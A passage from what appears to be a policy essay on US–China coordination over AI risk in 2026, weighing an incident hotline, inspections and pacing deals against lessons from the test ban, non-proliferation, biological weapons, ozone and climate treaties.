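Amodei calls this kind of channel a hotline, although the White House did not use that word. The fact sheet contains no promise to slow development, test models or admit inspectors, and it does not define an incident. Its terms on coal are more specific, stating that China will import at least 10 million metric tons in each of the next two years. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control.

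Even so, a working channel would be useful. If a swarm like the one in July broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a prompt message could prevent retaliation. But American officials would need to know what had happened before they could explain it, and domestic rules on incident reporting would determine how quickly an American company told them. Those rules are an early stage that would directly improve even a very small agreement with China.

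Supporters of the early stages might like to credit them with the channel, but the dates make that difficult.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The United States brings a proposal for an AI safety dialogue to the Beijing summit |
| July | The press reports that AI talks are planned for September; OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan, and Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators |
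| 19–20 September | Treasury Secretary Bessent proposes a notification mechanism for AI incidents |
| 24–25 September | The summit takes place, and the White House announces the channel |
| 29 September | Six technology leaders sign the White House Accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR's evaluators have access |
| November | Qiushi publishes its essay |

The accord and the evaluators' access came after the channel, so they cannot have caused it. Amodei's essay came before it, but ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* mentions the American dialogue proposal in May. Bessent had said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, but he also proposed the most concrete piece of cooperation between the two countries, the notification mechanism. He described it to reporters after talks in New York with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to Sada El-Balad's *البيت الأبيض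 يعلن عن قرار عاجل بشان العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*.

The July break-in may have pushed both governments towards the channel, but so may their wish to keep the trade truce. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) had already credited the May meeting with framing AI issues more pragmatically. Small deals are also possible without the early stages. In November 2024, when no AI company had embedded evaluators, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for cooperation on AI.

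These events also don't show that Amodei's plan was harmless. The angry editorials appeared ten days before the summit and the channel followed anyway, but a less hostile essay might have allowed more than a channel. We can't observe what would have happened in September if Anthropic had said nothing. For inspections and incident reports, it seems reasonable to assume that q1 − q0 is small and perhaps slightly positive, and to decide on them mainly for their own value. A coalition that combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls could change the chance of a deal much more, but the evidence doesn't establish whether it would raise or lower it.

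### Three ways to approach Beijing

In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls would protect the American lead if the talks failed. The most serious objection is that China gets very little for signing. If the controls stay whatever China does, China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept the means to stay ahead. The Brussels Times argues that Beijing would be accepting a limit just as it catches up in models and builds electricity capacity faster than the United States.

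Amodei's wording may add to the difficulty. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". Falcucci accepts that the export controls may be sound and would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose.

Controls have not prevented all cooperation, since the incident channel came while they were in force. In November, just before Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened the rules on overseas data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. He still travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi. Amodei's combination therefore seems compatible with modest agreements. A shared speed limit would require far more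 of China, and nobody has tested whether China would accept one on these terms.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling". The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which Washington gives up throttling when China agrees to pace. The threat would make refusal less comfortable for China, whereas in Hoel's argument restraint offered for nothing in return makes refusal more comfortable. In the numerical example, a threat that would lower China's payoff from refusing by 3 would raise the most it would give from 4 units to 5.

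Like a promise of conditional restraint, such a threat works only if China believes it, and the 2025 trade war is the best reason for doubt. According to GZERO Media, Trump backed down after massive and effective Chinese retaliation. China can still retaliate effectively, since the September fact sheet mentions continuing American concern about rare earth shortages. However, McFaul suggests in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China depends on the world economy more than the United States depends on China's, though he also thinks a complete break is not feasible.

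A threat limited to chips would be easier to carry out, but its effect would fade as China built its own. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China began that effort long before the American restrictions. ChinaTalk reports that Beijing has refused even Nvidia chips that Washington had approved for export, though chip smuggling suggests that some buyers in China still want them. Salib's approach probably has its best chance in the next few years, while China is still short of chips. It also requires Washington to let China catch up somewhat if the deal holds, which many supporters of export controls would never accept.

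Jordan Ryan would include all countries from the start. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), an article for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, responds to a June essay by Amodei. Ryan argues that a virus designed with AI would spread regardless of alliances, that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a central role in setting standards. Eventually, a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

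This would answer China Daily's complaint about the guest list, and a process on methods would not reduce the American lead. Ryan himself raises the strongest objection. Negotiators spent about a decade on a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan concludes that governments should start early because verification is hard. That is a good argument for investing in verification, but it doesn't show that the General Assembly is the right place to work on it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect such an inclusive group to reach a weak agreement, and ten years is far too long if Amodei is even roughly right about the next twelve months.

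A UN process would be most useful as an addition to American inspections and direct talks with China. It could give countries that build no frontier models a say in what a safety test must cover, and it would give China a forum where Americans had not written the first draft. American companies could let evaluators in without waiting for the UN process.

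## Earlier treaties that stopped at a first stage or began without a rival

Diplomats have often had to choose between a partial agreement and none. They chose the partial one for nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. These agreements are all decades old, so we can see what each early stage achieved while a later stage failed or an important country stayed out.

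### Nuclear tests

The treaty that banned some nuclear tests in 1963 began as an attempt to ban them all. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the failure of the full ban to a dispute over inspections. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT). But a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismometer, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three inspections a year and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the two governments never agreed on a number.

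American analysts had made the dispute harder to resolve by overestimating how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and so how many inspections a ban would need. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that "the treaty banned only what could be seen".

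The partial ban was worth having for its effect on health alone. Burr and Montford cite a study by American health agencies that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. According to the website Nuclear Power, the yearly radiation dose from global fallout has dropped from about 130 microsieverts in 1963 to about 10. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but their tests fell far short of cancelling this benefit. In *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the Arms Control Association counts 73 atmospheric tests by those two countries, including a few French ones from before the treaty, and 455 by the three nuclear powers that signed.

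The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was less successful at containing China. Kennedy's advisers hoped it would isolate Beijing and put pressure on its weapons programme. Chinese leaders understood this aim, and China exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing.

The most serious charge against the Partial Test Ban Treaty is that it reduced pressure for a full ban. The physicist Bernard Feld called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Even Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), which calls the treaty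 a turning point in world history, accepts that popular pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major worry.

Boyer adds that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and the Arms Control Association's figures confirm this, with 229 in 1964–68 and 183 in 1958–62. However, the earlier period includes a moratorium of almost three years, and Soviet tests fell from 172 to 75 between the two periods. Testing moved underground, but the world total fell slightly, from 368 to about 340. The voluntary moratorium is also a warning, because after Khrushchev broke it in September 1961, the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962.

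Boyer attributes the public's apathy partly to the treaty, but also to the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis, enthusiasm for nuclear power, and a strategic debate so technical that few citizens could follow it. Even so, the treaty probably delayed a full ban, because underground tests frightened people much less than radioactive milk did. A rule that applied only to AI models released to the public would have the same weakness. The visible accidents might stop while development continued inside the companies, where few people could see it.

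The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of them have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

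The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, built its monitoring network anyway. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of 321 planned stations and 14 of 16 laboratories, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the certified stations, 155 record shock waves in the ground, 54 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 73 sample the air for radioactive particles or gas.

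North Korea's nuclear tests are the only ones the network has had to detect this century. The table combines station counts from the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* with location estimates from its *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2013).

| North Korean test | Share of network running | Stations that recorded it | Estimated area of the explosion | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
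| October 2006 | 60% | More than 20 seismic | 880 km² | Found in Canada two weeks later |
| May 2009 | About 75% | More than 60 seismic | 265 km² | None found |
| February 2013 | Over 85% | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | 181 km² | Found later in Japan and Russia |

The network also detected both tests in 2016 and the one in September 2017, which more than 100 stations recorded. It can now identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, a tenth of the size the 1958 experts considered for underground tests.

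The missing later stage still matters for smaller tests. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) replied that it had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell what had caused them. A seismic expert told NPR (2026) much the same, and China denied the charge. A member could demand an inspection of the site only once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia in 2026.

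Floyd also said that Russia still runs all 32 of its stations and sends the data to Vienna, three years after revoking its ratification. The CTBTO certified another station in China in 2025. Rivals that refuse a treaty may therefore still help build the means of checking it. This cooperation, along with the research that preceded the network, is the best precedent for investing in AI verification now. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2013), an international group of scientists began that research in 1976, twenty years before there was a full test ban.

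The network deserves less credit for the end of testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty existed, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume. The comparison with AI also fails at a crucial point, because instruments in other countries can detect an explosion through rock and air, whereas most of the proposed ways to verify an AI agreement need equipment or people inside the data centre, and therefore its owner's consent.

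### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Baruch Plan

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, limits who may have nuclear weapons. Most members promised never to acquire them and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the countries that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament, a later stage that has not been reached. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

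In March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Countries that never wanted a bomb were the most willing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many others relied on American protection, so the low number alone doesn't prove the treaty worked. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

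The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could work without France and China because its most important promise was the one countries without nuclear weapons made to each other. A government that gave up the bomb chiefly wanted its neighbours to do the same, and a French signature would have made little difference. China's absence was more harmful. American intelligence concluded that China had given Pakistan a nuclear weapon design in the early 1980s.

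Inspectors under the treaty normally visited only the sites that a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member that had regularly admitted them, had been running a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gave inspectors wider rights of access. OpenAI's embedded evaluators are in a similar position to inspectors before the protocol, because the company decides which models and records they see.

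*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that a similar regime may be a necessary foundation for AI governance but would probably be less effective than the one for nuclear weapons has been. A thief can copy a finished model, unlike enriched uranium. The treaty also restrained countries that were behind, whereas the early stages of Amodei's plan would restrain the leaders.

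In 1946, the United States tried to settle everything in one agreement. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority to control nuclear energy. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch quoted the commission's mandate to proceed by "separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree which stage came first.

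Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin by banning the weapons and destroying the stocks. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Moscow thought fair negotiations impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, put the American stock at only about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946 and two dozen two years later. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union.

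The commission adopted its report on the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Moscow later offered to impose the ban and the controls at the same time, but this did not lead to an agreement either. A better order of steps might not have helped, since the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think a deal was possible or even desirable. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe similarly warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that broad support for radical schemes of control can be "tenuous and cynical".

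No part of Baruch's plan was useful on its own, because none of it would begin until both sides had accepted the whole. The IAEA, which began in 1957 with much weaker powers, could at least start inspecting. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei applies this comparison to superintelligence and suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful authority.

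The dispute over which step comes first could easily recur if the United States asks China to slow down while American export controls remain. It doesn't arise for embedded evaluators or incident reports, since these don't require China to do anything first. The analogy is also weaker because the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, whereas Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, so both countries now have something dangerous to restrain.

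### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Verification was the missing later stage. Talks to add it collapsed in 2001, almost thirty years after the convention was signed.

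The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) later mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

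This is the best example for anyone who expects China to sign an AI agreement and cheat. The convention may also have increased the danger to countries that complied with it, because a government that thinks a treaty has removed a threat has less reason to develop vaccines or look for hidden laboratories. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were working on strains that resisted existing antibiotics.

The United States lost less than it might have. President Nixon had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because nuclear weapons already provided a stronger deterrent. The Oxford paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Nuclear weapons could substitute for biological ones, but advanced AI may have no substitute, so a country that kept an AI agreement while its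 rival cheated could suffer far more than the United States did.

But the mistake in the convention was relying on a rival's promise with no way to check it. A quick, unverified AI pact with Beijing would repeat that mistake. Putting METR inside Anthropic is quite different, because it doesn't depend on a promise from China. The White House Accord comes closer to repeating the mistake at home, because its signatories choose their own auditors and the public may assume the companies are being checked more thoroughly than they are.

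A biological weapons laboratory can fit inside a vaccine plant and use the same equipment. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes so many chips and so much electricity that a government could hide a data centre's purpose more easily than the data centre itself.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. About two dozen governments signed at the start, but not China or India. The first version required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little to save the ozone layer. The founders strengthened it repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved.

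An early stage also came before the protocol. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 without waiting for Europe or Japan. By 1986, American manufacturers faced the prospect of further rules at home, so they began to support international controls that would bind their foreign competitors too.

The United States also stood to gain from acting alone. The economist Scott Barrett, in "Montreal versus Kyoto" (1999), reports an official American estimate that carrying out the Montreal Protocol alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer. If every other country took part, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. In the test for early stages, v was by this estimate more than sixty times c even if no other country followed.

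Trade limits helped bring more countries into the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by joining or by proving that it followed the rules without joining. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. The fund started at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member had joined by 2009, but the trade limits and the fund were introduced so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

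China's record under the protocol is mixed. It officially ended CFC production in 2007. In 2018, scientists found that worldwide emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had started to rise, and a year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell sharply. Foreign instruments could detect the cheating because CFC-11 drifts across borders, which evidence of a forbidden training run would not do.

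The Montreal Protocol limited trade in CFCs, but China could regain access by accepting the same rules as everyone else. American chip controls include no such condition, since no safety rule that China could adopt today would entitle it to the best American chips. The controls may protect the American lead, but they give China no reason to join an agreement. The protocol's founders also had substitutes for CFCs that their companies could sell, whereas an AI company that gives up a more capable model has no harmless version to sell instead.

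### The climate and leakage

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the closest of these cases to a one-sided slowdown. It required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–12 to about 5% below 1990 levels on average, and it set no limit for China or any other developing country. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any such arrangement, for much the same reason Bessent gave against pausing AI. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

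Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that fully participated complied, though nine of them needed to buy credits from abroad. Compliance was easy for Russia and Ukraine, whose industries had shrunk before the protocol existed. Over the same period, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half.

Most of the growth in outsiders' emissions, however, would have happened without Kyoto. Leakage is only the part that the members' restraint caused, and economists have estimated it in three ways.

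Economic models usually predict modest leakage. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined 25 such studies and found that leakage from climate policies ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At that average, a coalition that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes lowers global emissions by 86 tonnes. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods lowered the average in the models to 6%.

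Kyoto looks much worse when imports are counted. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) compared 40 countries and found that Kyoto commitments reduced emissions at home by about 7% but did not reduce countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. On this evidence, the protocol had at best no effect on the world's emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to separate Kyoto's effect from China's rise, but this is difficult because China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter during the same years.

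By contrast, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market caused leakage in European manufacturing. This is encouraging for similarly mild policies, but it can't show what a strict policy would do, because the carbon price was low for years and the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to move.

As with carbon rules, leakage from an AI slowdown would depend heavily on how strict the rule is and how easily customers can buy elsewhere. A steelmaker needs years to build a plant in another country, but a business can switch to a Chinese AI model in an afternoon. But slower progress at the American frontier may also slow Chinese AI developers, whereas Chinese steelworks never depended on European ones. The most important difference is that in AI it also matters who is ahead, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm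 wherever it comes from. Even modest AI leakage could therefore do serious harm if it changed which country led.

Critics of AI coordination often draw a simpler lesson from climate agreements. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that under the 2015 Paris Agreement, "only the U.S. was baited into action" while China did nothing.

The complaint is partly right about the promises made under the Paris Agreement. The United States pledged to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, whereas China pledged mainly to stop its emissions from rising by around 2030 and to emit less for each unit of economic output. But each country chose its own target, nobody could enforce the targets, and the United States has left the agreement twice. China also installed more solar power in 2023 than the United States had built in its entire history.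 It had its own reasons for doing so, including cleaner air, less imported fuel and a large export industry, so the agreement deserves only limited credit.

The broader claim that such deals restrain only the West fits the Soviet Union's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention. It partly fits Kyoto, which set no limit on China's emissions but never bound the United States either. The claim is wrong about the 1963 test ban, which ended Soviet as well as American tests in the atmosphere, and about the Montreal Protocol, under which China closed its CFC plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons, many of them non-Western.

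### Which first stages were worth having

The five fields differ in three respects that seem to have affected how well the first stage worked.

| First stage | Could others check compliance? | Did members benefit while outsiders carried on? | Did outsiders lose by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Yes, from a distance | Yes, from less fallout | Very little |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly, at declared sites | Yes, if their neighbours joined | Some nuclear trade |
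| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Very little | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from trade records and the air | Yes, from less skin cancer | Yes |
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes, from national records | Very little | No |

Treaties helped their members most when the members themselves caused much of the danger. The three signatories of the 1963 treaty had caused most of the fallout, and the founders of the Montreal Protocol made most of the CFCs. American companies currently build most of the strongest AI models, so inspecting those models has the same advantage. A limit on the rate of American progress is more like Kyoto, because its benefit depends much more on what outsiders do.

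Being able to check compliance was not enough. Members of the Kyoto Protocol kept good records of their emissions but could not stop global emissions from rising. Still, the lack of any checks made the Biological Weapons Convention dangerous as well as weak, because members that complied could not tell that others were cheating. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was much safer in this respect, because its members knew it did not cover underground tests and kept monitoring them.

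The Montreal Protocol did best on every count, but it had the easiest problem. Substitutes were on the way, the cost was tiny compared with the benefit, and no army wanted CFCs. Anyone who cites only Montreal to support AI coordination, or only the Soviet anthrax programme to oppose it, is choosing the case that most favours their side.

The sample is also very small, so with three features and five treaties, many explanations would fit the results equally well. Some of the cases are not independent, since three come from the Cold War and involve the same two superpowers, and Barrett and others have long used Montreal and Kyoto as a contrasting pair. All five are famous agreements that governments signed, so first stages that collapsed during the talks are missing, except for the Baruch Plan. RAND, an American research organisation, chose a different set of comparisons when it looked for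 lessons for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

None of the technologies covered by the five treaties sped up its own development. The test ban negotiators could spend five years arguing about earthquakes and inspections and still reach a useful agreement. If AI models are already helping to build their successors, negotiators who take that long may find that the models they were discussing are obsolete.
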